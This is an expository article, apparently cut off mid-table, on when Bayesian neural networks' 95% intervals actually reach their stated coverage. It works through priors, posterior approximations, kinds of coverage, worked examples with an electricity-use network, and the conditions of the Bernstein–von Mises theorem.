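# When Bayesian neural networks' uncertainty intervals have the coverage they state

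## What a Bayesian neural network computes and what is claimed for it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match known examples. It produces a single setting of the weights, so the network gives one output for each input. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights. Different weights can give different outputs for the same input, and the spread of those outputs gives the user an interval with a stated probability, most often 95%.

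An interval's nominal level is its stated probability, and its coverage is the fraction of such intervals that contain the true value over repeated cases. If the two match, an engineer who relies on a thousand 95% intervals can expect about fifty to miss the true value and can plan for them. With 80% coverage, about two hundred would miss, and the engineer could not tell this from the intervals alone. Whether the two match depends on assumptions about the model, the data and the computation.

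### From weights to an interval

Take a small network that predicts a building's electricity use, y, from the outdoor temperature, x:

f(x, w) = c + v₁ tanh(a₁ + u₁x) + v₂ tanh(a₂ + u₂x) + v₃ tanh(a₃ + u₃x)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Each of the three tanh terms is a hidden unit, and w stands for all ten weights.

The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weights that the modeller assumes before seeing any data. A common choice gives each weight its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Ten weights drawn from the prior make one curve, so a prior over weights is also a prior over curves, though the prior over curves is hard to picture. *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) plots such curves for a network with 1,000 hidden units. Raising the standard deviation of the input weights from 1 to 5 made the curves much wigglier.

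The likelihood, p(D | w), is the assumed probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs and a setting of the weights. D stands for the data. In the usual regression model each observation equals the network's value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

y = f(x, w) + noise, with noise ~ N(0, σ²)

For independent observations, the likelihood is the product of one Gaussian density per observation. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

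p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The numerator is easy to compute for any single w. The denominator is the numerator integrated over all possible weights, an integral over ten dimensions here and millions in a modern network. Most of the practical difficulty of Bayesian neural networks comes from having no usable formula for this integral.

Ordinary training already has a place in this scheme. Minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights amounts to finding the peak of the posterior. The Cambridge physicist MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, set out this equivalence and remarked that it "adds little new at this stage". What is new is keeping the rest of the distribution. The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast for a new output y′ at a new input x′, averaged over the posterior:

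p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y′ | x′, w⁽ˢ⁾)

The right-hand side replaces the integral by an average over S sampled settings of the weights, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ˢ⁾.

Suppose a sampling program has produced 4,000 such settings. To get an interval at a temperature x′, the user evaluates all 4,000 networks there, sorts the results, and drops the lowest 100 and the highest 100. The remaining range holds 95% of the posterior probability, so it is a 95% credible interval for the function value f(x′, w). To get an interval for the next meter reading, the user adds a separate random draw of noise to each of the 4,000 values before sorting and trimming. For a classifier, averaging over the networks gives a probability for each label, and the user builds a 95% label set by adding labels, most probable first, until their total probability reaches 95%.

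### Two sources of width

The interval for the reading is the wider of the two, because uncertainty about the function and noise in the outputs both contribute to it. When the noise is independent of the weights, their variances add:

variance of y′ = variance of f(x′, w) over the posterior + σ²

If the 4,000 function values at x′ follow a Gaussian with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.3, in rescaled units, the 95% interval for the function runs from 1.41 to 2.59. With a noise level σ of 0.4, the total standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the 95% interval for a new reading runs from 1.02 to 2.98. Even if the model is perfect, the narrower interval contains only about 76% of new readings because it leaves out the noise, so confusing the two intervals can easily lead to a wrong verdict. Held-out data can test the wider interval directly, but not the narrower one, because nobody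 observes the function value without noise.

The literature calls uncertainty about the function epistemic and noise in the outputs aleatoric. More data reduce only the epistemic part, so in the example no number of readings brings the interval for a new one below about ±0.78. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention and that the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the class of model and the inputs. For example, electricity use drops on public holidays. In a network that has only temperature as input, that drop is part of the noise. If a holiday indicator is added, the network can learn the drop, so uncertainty about it is epistemic and shrinks as more holidays are recorded.

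### Ways of approximating the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would draw from the exact posterior if it ran long enough. Each step gives the current weights a random push, uses gradients to follow the resulting path through weight space, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that keeps the samples consistent with the posterior. This takes a lot of computation. Neal's run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 11 days on one graphics card for 500 iterations, with a network of 239,370 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Stochastic-gradient sampling reduces the computation by using only a small batch of the data for each step. It also adds noise of a chosen size, so that training keeps moving through the posterior instead of converging to a peak.

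Other methods fit a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. Variational inference picks the closest member of a convenient family of distributions, typically one with an independent Gaussian for every weight. The ten-weight network then needs twenty numbers, a mean and a spread for each weight. The Laplace approximation trains the network in the ordinary way and places a Gaussian at the peak it finds, wide where the posterior is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off hidden units at random. It keeps switching units off at prediction time and treats repeated runs as posterior samples, an interpretation that Gillis and Trappenberg credit to a 2016 paper by Gal and Ghahramani. Experiments are needed to determine how close each method comes to the exact posterior.

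It is less clear whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. They average the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, without explicitly using a prior or posterior. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in a position paper advocating Bayesian deep learning, call this effective for approximating the posterior predictive distribution. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in a position paper advocating sampling methods, accept ensembles as a strong baseline but hold that they validly approximate the posterior only in special cases. Each training run ends at a single point in weight space, which carries no information about the spread around it. The share of runs that end in a given region depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, and need not match the region's posterior probability.

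Still, the two statements, both from papers Rügamer co-wrote, are compatible, because an average over a handful of well-scattered networks may come close to the posterior predictive average even though the networks are not posterior samples. The difference matters more for intervals than for averages, because ten networks are too few to estimate a 2.5% tail directly, so the user has to assume a shape for the distribution.

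For an energy prediction competition in 1993, MacKay trained about twenty networks for each problem, ranked them by their error on held-out data and averaged the predictions of the best ones, a procedure "intended to mimic the Bayesian predictions".

### The claim and what it is for

In the early 1990s, researchers promised that Bayesian neural networks would provide error bars. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, offered "quantified estimates of the error bars" on a network's weights and output. Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, used the same phrase for the uncertainty of a prediction. MacKay's framework relied on a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, and Neal thought he could improve on it. In *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, he argued that hybrid Monte Carlo, now called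 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, could approximate the true predictive distribution arbitrarily closely.

"True" here refers to the distribution that Bayes' rule yields from the chosen prior and likelihood. That distribution may not match real-world frequencies, and more computation does not show whether it does.

Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reports good results with large networks on small data sets, and concludes that a Bayesian need not limit the size of the network to suit the size of the data set. In his 2022 talk, Neal argued that a network as small as the one above is not a reasonable model, because the real function is seldom a sum of three tanh curves, whereas a network with enough hidden units can approximate any function closely. Averaging over the posterior should then prevent overfitting, however little data there is, "if the model and prior are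 set up correctly".

That condition is important. Enlarging the network makes it more plausible that some setting of the weights fits the truth, but it also leaves fewer data points per weight, so the prior has more influence on the interval's position and width. Yet according to the thesis, a prior over weights has "no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". With little data, the guarantee therefore depends most on the prior, which is the part of the model that the modeller understands least. Neal wrote that a validation set is unnecessary in principle, but he called holding out some data prudent.

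Recent papers make the claim in terms of trust and safety. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write that the Bayesian perspective "is often viewed as a pathway toward trustworthy AI". Their caveat is about the computation required and the need for better approximations. Papamarkou and colleagues hold that "reliable epistemic uncertainty is more relevant than ever" and expect Bayesian methods to help build systems for safety-critical decisions. By 2026 supporters sounded more impatient. Sommer and Rügamer call principled uncertainty quantification the field's "long-standing yet unfulfilled promise". They think sampling can now fulfil it with about as much computation as ordinary training, although they grant that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation.

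These phrases describe error bars as quantified, reliable or principled, but none of them gives a coverage rate. Calling an interval "principled" does not mean it is right 95% of the time. Supporters also give only a partial account of what is missing. Papamarkou and colleagues name posterior computation and the choice of prior as the two main challenges. They argue that averaging over several model structures reduces the harm from misspecification, where no setting of the model reproduces the process behind the data. That may well be true, but it is a weaker result than restoring coverage to the nominal level.

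How much this matters depends on the use. Papamarkou and colleagues list several:

- handing a case to a human expert when the model's uncertainty is high, in medicine for example
- choosing which data points to label next, known as active learning
- planning costly experiments in chemistry and materials science
- catching confident errors by language models, such as the wrong answers that two chat assistants gave in January 2024 about a text code for sulphuric acid

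Active learning depends mostly on ranking points correctly by uncertainty. If every interval is half as wide as it should be, a rule that picks the widest still picks the same points. But with the same error, a hospital that refers a case to a doctor whenever the interval exceeds a fixed width would refer too few patients, and its staff would believe the remaining predictions to be safer than they are.

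MacKay's entry won the 1993 competition by a clear margin, which is good evidence for his predictions but almost none for his error bars, because the organisers did not ask for them. The electricity part of the contest tested the networks on a later period than the one they were trained on. Their root-mean-square error on electricity use rose from 28.0 on the training data to 64.7 on the test data. The building turned out to be a university engineering centre in Texas. Its students had stayed away for a couple of weeks after the staff holiday ended, and its computer science department had moved out. An interval scaled to the training errors would have been less than half as wide as the later period required, and computing the posterior more exactly would not have widened it to account for the department's move.

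A 95% interval from a Bayesian neural network therefore depends on different kinds of assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the electricity network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample size | Enough data, relative to the size of the model, for the data to outweigh the prior | Thirty readings for ten weights |
| Likelihood | Some setting of the weights, with the assumed noise, reproduces the process behind the data | Readings scatter more on hot days, but the model has a single σ |
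| Posterior computation | The samples or the fitted approximation match the exact posterior | The sampler stays near one good setting of the weights and misses others |
| Prior | Curves like the true one have reasonable probability before any data arrive | The prior favours gentle curves, but use jumps when the cooling switches on |
| Same data in training and deployment | New cases come from the same process as the training cases | A department moves to another building |

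## Deciding which kind of coverage is claimed

Coverage is a share of repeated cases, so "95%" has no definite meaning until the user knows what repeats. With the electricity network, an engineer could fit the same model to many buildings whose curves scatter as the prior assumes. She could also stay with one building, collect thirty readings from it again and again, and refit each time. Or she could compare the intervals with meter readings that the network has never seen. These repetitions correspond to different claims:

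- Prior-averaged coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value when each repetition draws a new truth from the prior and new data from the likelihood.
- Frequentist coverage is the share that contain the true value when the truth stays fixed and only the data set changes. It can differ from one truth to another. A 95% confidence interval, the standard frequentist tool, must reach at least 95% for every possible truth.
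- Predictive coverage is the share of intervals that contain a new observation.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) concentrates on prediction, which held-out data can test directly. Coverage of a neural network's weights is of little use. Reordering the three hidden units of the electricity network, or flipping the signs of all the weights in a unit, leaves the curve unchanged, so 48 settings of the weights give the same forecast. The true value that matters is the function's value at some input.

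Predictive coverage can be marginal or conditional. Marginal coverage averages over all inputs from a population, here all the hours of a year, while conditional coverage refers to one input or a group of inputs, such as hot hours. Suppose 90% of hours are mild and 10% are hot, and the intervals contain 98% of the readings in mild hours but only 68% in hot ones. Marginal coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, the stated level, but for an operator planning for heat waves, the intervals miss about a third of the readings in hot hours. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee conditional coverage at every input.

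### Coverage averaged over the prior

Exact 95% credible intervals have 95% prior-averaged coverage by construction. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the manual for the Bayesian computation program Stan, proves this with a simulation. The simulation draws weights w from the prior, then data D from the likelihood given w. Among simulated pairs with the same D, the weights follow the posterior p(w | D) by Bayes' rule. The credible interval C(D) holds 95% of the posterior, so it contains the true value in 95% of those pairs. This is true for every D, so it is also true across all the pairs.

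Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, write the argument as integrals. For the function value f(x, w), with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

average coverage = ∫∫ 1[f(x, w) ∈ C(D)] p(D | w) p(w) dD dw

= ∫ { ∫ 1[f(x, w) ∈ C(D)] p(w | D) dw } p(D) dD

= ∫ 0.95 p(D) dD = 0.95

The result doesn't depend on the number of data points or weights, so it holds even with three readings and a million weights. It also holds for a new observation at any chosen input. Under these assumptions, posterior predictive intervals therefore have the right conditional coverage, averaged over the prior.

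All of this depends on the first two steps of the simulation, in which the truth comes from the prior and the data come from the likelihood. A real building has one fixed curve, which was not drawn from a Gaussian distribution over weights. In *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, Bayarri and Berger (2003) argue that a statistician uses a procedure on a series of different real problems, so its average coverage over those problems is what matters in practice. For a firm that fitted the same network to thousands of buildings, that average would be 95% if the buildings' curves varied as the prior describes, but there is no general reason why it should be 95% otherwise.

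### One observation with a Gaussian prior

The smallest useful example has one unknown number θ, one observation y from N(θ, 1), and the prior N(0, 1). Bayes' rule gives the posterior N(y/2, 1/2). Its standard deviation is 0.707, so the 95% credible interval is

y/2 ± 1.386

The posterior mean is half of y because the prior and the observation carry equal weight. If θ is 0, pulling the estimate towards zero helps, and the interval contains θ in 99.4% of data sets. If θ is 3, a typical observation of 3 gives an interval from 0.11 to 2.89, which misses θ. The interval contains θ only when y exceeds about 3.23, which happens in 41% of data sets.

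Since y = θ + ε, where ε is the noise, the error of the posterior mean is y/2 − θ = (ε − θ)/2. θ and ε are independent with variance 1, so this error has variance 1/2. That equals the posterior variance, so the coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%.

| True θ | Credible interval for θ: y/2 ± 1.386 | Confidence interval for θ: y ± 1.960 | Predictive interval for a new observation: y/2 ± 2.400 |
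| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% | 96.8% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 95% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 95% | 78.9% |
| Average over the prior | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The credible interval is 29% narrower than the confidence interval, but its coverage is poor when the true θ is unlikely under the prior. Coverage exceeds 95% when θ is within about 1.13 of zero, which is true of roughly three quarters of draws from the prior. Harris and Breheny work the same example with 80% intervals and point out that any non-uniform prior produces this pattern. The predictive interval's coverage falls less, because much of its width comes from the noise in the new observation, which does not depend on the prior. Good predictive coverage is therefore weak evidence that the interval for the function is right.

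If the true values have a standard deviation of 2, twice what the prior assumes, the credible interval's average coverage falls to about 78%. *Bayesian calibration*, a course page from the University of British Columbia, shows the same effect in a simulation of rocket launch success rates. The true rates came from a uniform distribution, but the analysis used a prior concentrated around 0.2. Coverage fell short of the nominal 90% with 10 launches, but the gap soon closed with more launches. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions for this recovery, though a large network may not meet them.

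### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a result about coherent forecasters that seems to need no assumption about the world. A forecaster is coherent if his probabilities all come from one joint distribution. Suppose he states a 75% interval each evening for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, and updates when he learns the outcome a day later. He must then give probability one to the event that, in the long run, 75% of his intervals contain the temperature. The same holds for any infinite selection of days, provided that whether a day is selected depends only on what he knew the evening before.

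In Dawid's proof, each day scores 1 if the interval contains the temperature and 0 if it does not, and the day's error is that score minus 0.75. Under the forecaster's own distribution, this error has an expected value of zero whatever happened earlier. Dawid multiplies the error on the kth selected day by 1/k. The variances of the weighted errors add up to no more than π²/24, so the sum of the weighted errors converges to a finite value, which implies that the plain average of the errors converges to zero.

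That argument relies only on the forecaster's own expectations, not on the actual weather. In a comment printed with the article, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so they expect to be calibrated, but they would probably be proved wrong within days. Someone with the opposite conviction would also expect to be calibrated. Good and bad forecasters both expect this, so the expectation is not evidence that any particular forecaster is calibrated.

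Dawid found the result troubling because a forecaster whose intervals had missed far too often for years would still have to expect perfect calibration, and would stop being coherent if he corrected his forecasts for past misses. Dawid doubted that any distribution could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) showed by counterexample in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can be. For any forecaster, there is a possible world in which the chance of rain always differs from his forecast, such as one where it is 80% on every day for which he announces 30%.

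In Dawid's view, the dilemma is harmless when the forecaster is a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a system tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. A Bayesian neural network is such a system, so its users can correct its intervals using held-out data without worrying about coherence.

The theorem also relies on daily feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback, forecasters need further conditions even to expect to be calibrated. This matters because engineers often fit a network once and then use it for thousands of predictions, whose errors share a source. In the Gaussian example, if θ and y are both 3, the predictive interval runs from −0.90 to 3.90 and contains 82% of later observations, however many arrive. The 95% is an average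 across fitted models, so even when all the assumptions hold, a thousand intervals from one fitted model may miss fifty times or nearly two hundred.

### Whether a posterior needs frequentist coverage

A Bayesian can reply that coverage of 41% at θ = 3 is no fault, because a posterior is not meant to have frequentist coverage. Liu and Wasserman (2014), in the textbook chapter *Bayesian Inference*, write that frequentist inference is for finding procedures with long-run guarantees, whereas Bayesian inference is for stating and updating beliefs. They see no reason to expect the two kinds of probability to agree. The 41% is an average over unobserved data sets, computed for a true θ that is unknown in practice. Someone who has observed y = 3 wants to know where θ probably lies given that observation. If the prior and likelihood are right, the credible interval contains θ with 95% probability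 given y = 3, which a confidence interval does not guarantee.

The reply is good if the user believes the prior. It helps much less with neural networks, because few users believe the Gaussian prior they place on the weights.

Some statisticians reject the reply altogether. Wasserman (2012) agrees with Donald Fraser, who called it "misrepresentation" to present a statement as a probability when it can fail to approximate confidence. Bayarri and Berger are more accommodating, but they think Bayesians should also care how often their intervals contain the unknown value in the long run. They write that "something would be seriously wrong" if a Bayesian's 90% intervals did so only about 70% of the time in practice.

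They also show that uneven coverage can be tolerable. For a success rate estimated from 50 trials with a standard default prior, the coverage of slightly modified 95% intervals ranges from 88.4% to 100%, depending on the true rate. Averaged over a modest range of nearby rates, coverage is always close to 95%, which is good enough for someone whose problems have true rates that vary by at least that much.

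Good coverage averaged over many possible truths is not enough when only one truth matters. A constant of nature has one value, and particle physicists have traditionally reported confidence intervals for such quantities, as Haußmann and colleagues note. Astronomers who study an individual star have a similar need. In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce posteriors for the properties of stars from their spectra, using a catalogue that over-represented some kinds of star. For large regions of possible true values, the resulting 90% sets had almost no chance of containing the truth. The owner of one building likewise needs the intervals to contain that building's readings, which good average coverage over hypothetical buildings does not ensure.

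Requiring correct coverage for every conceivable truth would be too strict. Rubin, in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, considers a Bayesian version of that goal "essentially impossible in practice". He recommends using Bayesian models to construct procedures and frequentist methods to evaluate them, in realistic situations broader than those the models assume. Little argued for a similar compromise in *Calibrated Bayes*, his 2005 address to the American Statistical Association. It suits neural networks well because it uses the model to construct the interval but checks the coverage separately.

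### What data can and cannot settle

An assumption is unverifiable, in the sense used here, if finite data may refute it but cannot confirm it. If intervals are assumed to be independent and to have 95% coverage, a thousand of them could contain the truth only 800 times, but this is so improbable that anyone who saw it would reject the assumption. Data cannot confirm an assumption because other assumptions always fit the same finite data. For example, readings that have been independent so far may become dependent later, or the curve may spike at a temperature where nobody took a reading. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2012) argues that no test of a regression model can detect every form of dependence between observations, so a test can be powerful only against narrowly defined failures.

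An example from Dawid shows how easily a false model can pass a calibration check. A forecaster assumes that every day has the same chance of rain, independently of the day before, and his forecast settles at the overall share of wet days, say 30%. Rain does fall on 30% of all days, but it falls on 60% of the days that follow a wet day and 17% of those that follow a dry one. Checking only the days after rain reveals this dependence, which no check on all days together can do.

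The electricity network's likelihood can be partly tested in this way. If the residuals spread out on hot days, the assumption of a single noise level is wrong. Residuals that look even don't rule out other errors in the likelihood. The prior is harder to test because one building provides only one true function, but data can still conflict with it. In the Gaussian example, the prior and likelihood together imply that y follows N(0, 2), so the probability of an observation at least 5 away from zero is about 1 in 2,500. Such an observation would be evidence against the prior or the likelihood, but it wouldn't show which is wrong. Data from many similar buildings would allow a stronger test of the prior.

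Whether the computation reached the posterior is a mathematical question that meter readings don't directly test. If sampling runs from different starting points disagree, at least one has failed, but runs that agree may all have missed the same region. Simulation can also partly test whether the sample is large enough. This involves choosing a true curve, generating many data sets of thirty readings, refitting the network to each and counting how often the intervals contain the curve. The result applies only to the curves simulated.

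The assumption that future cases will resemble the training cases is the hardest to test before use. An engineer can compare new temperatures with old ones as soon as they arrive, but can detect a change in how the building responds to temperature only from later meter readings. By then, people may already have relied on the intervals.

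## Checking whether the sample is large enough

An engineer with one building needs coverage for that building's curve. Averaging over the prior does not provide this, but a large enough sample can. In the Gaussian example with θ = 3, the coverage of the 95% credible interval rises from 41% with one observation to 86% with 10, 94.1% with 100 and 94.9% with 1,000. The prior shifts the estimate towards zero by 3/(n + 1) on average, while the interval extends 1.96/√(n + 1) to each side. The shift shrinks faster than the interval, so its effect on coverage becomes negligible as n grows.

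The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the usual reason for reading a credible interval as a confidence interval. For a wide class of models, the two agree as the sample grows, but the theorem doesn't give the sample size needed. Haußmann and colleagues warn that credible and confidence sets can still differ in finite samples, particularly when the prior is informative. Neural networks also violate several of the theorem's conditions.

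### The theorem and its conditions

Let w₀ be the setting of the weights that generated the data, and let ŵ be the maximum likelihood estimate, the setting under which the observed data are most probable. As the number of observations n grows,

p(w | D) ≈ N(ŵ, I(w₀)⁻¹/n)

The approximation holds in total variation, which means that the two distributions come to agree on the probability of every set of weights. I(w₀) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly one observation reacts to small changes in the weights. In the regression model it is

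I(w₀) = E[∇f(x, w₀) ∇f(x, w₀)ᵀ] / σ²

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight, and E averages over the inputs.

Reiß and Schmidt-Hieber (2018), in *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery*, give a compact version of the conditions. For a network, the ones that matter are these:

- The number of weights stays fixed while n grows.
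- One setting w₀ generated the data, and every other setting implies different data.
- The Fisher information at w₀ is invertible.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around w₀.

Nominal coverage follows because the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ varies across data sets as much as the posterior spreads around it. Across data sets, ŵ is approximately N(w₀, I(w₀)⁻¹/n). Take a single parameter and write s for its standard deviation. In 95% of data sets, ŵ is within 1.96s of w₀. The credible interval is ŵ ± 1.96s, so it contains w₀ in those same data sets. The same argument applies to the function value f(x, w), because its posterior variance and sampling variance both approach ∇fᵀ I(w₀)⁻¹ ∇f / n. This formula requires the Fisher information I(w₀) to be invertible.

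Coverage depends more on the match between the two spreads than on the Gaussian shape, as an example from Reiß and Schmidt-Hieber shows. Suppose each of n observations equals θ plus exponential noise with mean 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is the smallest observation, which exceeds θ by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1/n. For large n, under the posterior, θ lies below the smallest observation by an amount with the same distribution. The interval of length 3/n ending at the smallest observation therefore holds 95% of the posterior and contains θ in 95% of data sets. When the model is wrong, the spreads generally differ, so credible sets may not reach their nominal coverage even with unlimited data, as *Variational bagging* (2025) notes.

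### The conditions in a neural network

The electricity network does not meet the condition that there is a single true setting of the weights, because 48 settings produce each curve. This does little harm, because the engineer could require the input weights to be positive and in increasing order, u₁ < u₂ < u₃, which would leave one setting for each curve and change no forecast.

Many modern networks replace tanh with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The equivalent settings now form a continuous curve along which the output stays the same, so the Fisher information has no inverse at any point. Fixing the size of each unit's incoming weights would remove this redundancy too, but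 ReLU networks have others. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, point out that mathematicians fully understand the symmetries of networks with smooth or saturating hidden units, but only some of those in ReLU networks.

Redundant units cause more trouble. Suppose two tanh curves are enough to describe the building exactly, so that one true setting has v₃ = 0. The third unit then contributes nothing, whatever its position a₃ and slope u₃, so the derivatives of the output with respect to a₃ and u₃ are zero and the Fisher information has two rows of zeros. The same curve also arises if the third unit duplicates the second and the two split the weight the second had, or if the third unit is flat and the constant c compensates. These families of settings cross each other, and near the crossings the posterior is far from Gaussian. Relabelling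 the units doesn't remove the crossings. Users often choose a network with more units than they expect to need, so redundancy is common.

An almost redundant unit is nearly as bad as a fully redundant one. If v₃ is 0.05 and its standard error is about 1/√n, the engineer needs 1,600 readings to put v₃ two standard errors from zero. With fewer readings, the Gaussian approximation can be poor even though every condition of the theorem holds.

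Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for singular models, which are those whose Fisher information is not invertible. In an ordinary model with d parameters, log p(D) contains a penalty of (d/2) log n for the model's size. Watanabe showed that in a singular model the penalty is λ log n, where λ, the learning coefficient, is at most d/2 and can be far smaller. When the model is correct, the average prediction error of the exact posterior falls as λ/n. This helps explain how a network with many weights can predict well from a modest amount of data. However, both results are about averages, and neither gives the probability that an interval contains the truth.

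The number of weights can also exceed the number of observations. In regression with one output, each reading constrains the weights in one direction, so with d weights and n readings, only the prior limits the weights in at least d − n directions. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights, and its usual training set, from the ImageNet challenge, has about 1.28 million photographs, or one for every twenty weights. A photograph with a thousand possible labels can constrain more than one direction, so these counts alone don't prove that some directions are limited only by the prior. But they are far from the conditions of a theorem in which the number of weights stays fixed and the data grow without limit.

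Versions of the theorem exist for models whose number of parameters grows with the data. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025), which treats posteriors updated batch by batch, requires the number of observations to be much larger than the square of the number of parameters, and for its final bound, much larger than the cube. With ten weights, the square is 100 and the cube is 1,000, but the engineer has only thirty readings. For ResNet-50, the square is about 650 trillion. A dataset of 1.28 million images would be enough only for a model with far fewer than 1,100 parameters, or 110 under the stricter condition.

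These conditions are for a proof about all the parameters jointly, and an interval for one function value may need a much smaller sample. It is hard to tell from the literature how much smaller. *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (2018) studies the size of the coverage error in regressions with a growing number of terms, and reports that few quantitative results exist for bands around a whole curve.

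A user can look for signs that the sample is too small by refitting with a different prior. In the Gaussian example, doubling the prior's standard deviation changes the interval from y/2 ± 1.386 to 0.8y ± 1.753 when there is one observation. With 100 observations, the half-width changes only from 0.195 to 0.196. A large change in the intervals shows that the data have not outweighed the prior, but a small change is weaker evidence that they have, because both priors may rule out the same kinds of curve.

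### Models without a fixed number of parameters

Neal recommended using networks large enough to approximate any function. The natural description of such a network is a nonparametric model, in which the unknown is a whole function with infinitely many parameters. The credible set is then often a ball containing every function whose root-mean-square difference from the posterior mean, taken over the inputs, is within some radius.

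Small errors in many parameters can ruin the coverage of such a ball. Suppose there are 10,000 unknown numbers, with 20 observations of each and noise of variance 1. The prior gives each number variance 1, but the true numbers have variance 2. About 94% of the individual 95% intervals still contain their number, but the 95% ball for all 10,000 numbers together contains the truth in only about 5% of data sets. The average squared error is 5% larger than the posterior implies. That difference would go unnoticed in one dimension, but over 10,000 dimensions the random variation nearly averages out, so the ball's radius allows for less than a 5% discrepancy. ResNet-50 has far less data for its size than this model, with 20 parameters for every observation.

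With infinitely many parameters, the problem can remain however large n becomes. In 1993 Dennis Cox studied regression with a Gaussian prior on smooth curves, and he drew the true curve from that prior so that the prior was correct. Coverage of the credible regions tended to exceed the nominal level, but for almost every curve it fell below any positive level at infinitely many sample sizes. Coverage averaged over the prior still equals the nominal level at each sample size, because only a small share of curves have such low coverage at any one size. In 1999 David Freedman showed that the posterior and sampling distributions fail to agree even for an infinite list of Gaussian means, which is about the simplest infinite-dimensional model.

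In later work, *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (2013) reports that coverage is typically good when the prior favours rougher functions than the truth. If the prior favours smoother ones, the credible set can be far too small and its coverage can be zero. A smooth prior flattens real wiggles, which shifts the estimate, and it also narrows the posterior, so the interval is too short to make up for the shift. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) reports the same pattern when the data are indirect measurements of the function, with "disastrous" coverage for priors smoother than the truth and coverage approaching 100% for rougher ones. The rougher priors produce credible sets that are wider than necessary.

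Nobody knows the smoothness of a building's electricity curve in advance, so an adaptive method learns it from the data and sets the width accordingly. This can fail for frequentist confidence sets as well as Bayesian ones. The function can be written as a sum of waves of increasing frequency with coefficients θ₁, θ₂ and so on. If 10,000 readings give each coefficient a standard error of 0.01, and only the first ten seem to differ from zero, an adaptive method reports a ball of radius about 0.043. But if coefficients 11 to 1,000 are zero and the next 8,100 are each 0.001, the true function is at least 0.09 from the ball's centre, so the ball always misses it. This is hard to detect from the data, because each of those 8,100 coefficients is a tenth of its standard error, and a 5% test on the sum of their squares would detect them in only about one data set in six. A method could cover this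 function by always reporting a wide ball, but then it would not be adaptive.

Theorems about adaptive credible sets therefore exclude such functions by assumption. One assumption is self-similarity, which requires the function to look about as rough at fine scales as it does at coarse ones. A weaker one is the condition of polished tails. For some constants L, ρ and N₀, it requires

Σ θᵢ² over all i ≥ N  ≤  L × Σ θᵢ² over N ≤ i ≤ ρN,  for every N ≥ N₀

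The condition requires that all the waves beyond frequency N together carry not much more energy than the next block of waves alone. The example violates this for any moderate ρ and small N₀, because the blocks just after the tenth wave are empty and the energy comes later. No finite data set can confirm that a function has polished tails, because the condition covers infinitely many frequencies and only coefficients that stand out from the noise can be detected in the data.

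### Coverage theorems for networks

A few theorems establish coverage for Bayesian neural networks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (Wang and Ročková, 2020) and *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Liu, 2019) prove Bernstein–von Mises-type results for single numbers that summarise the function being estimated. *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks* (Franssen and Szabó, 2022) and *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about a sampling algorithm, prove that an enlarged credible ball covers the whole function.

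| Theorem | Quantity covered | Main conditions | Adjustment to the credible set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
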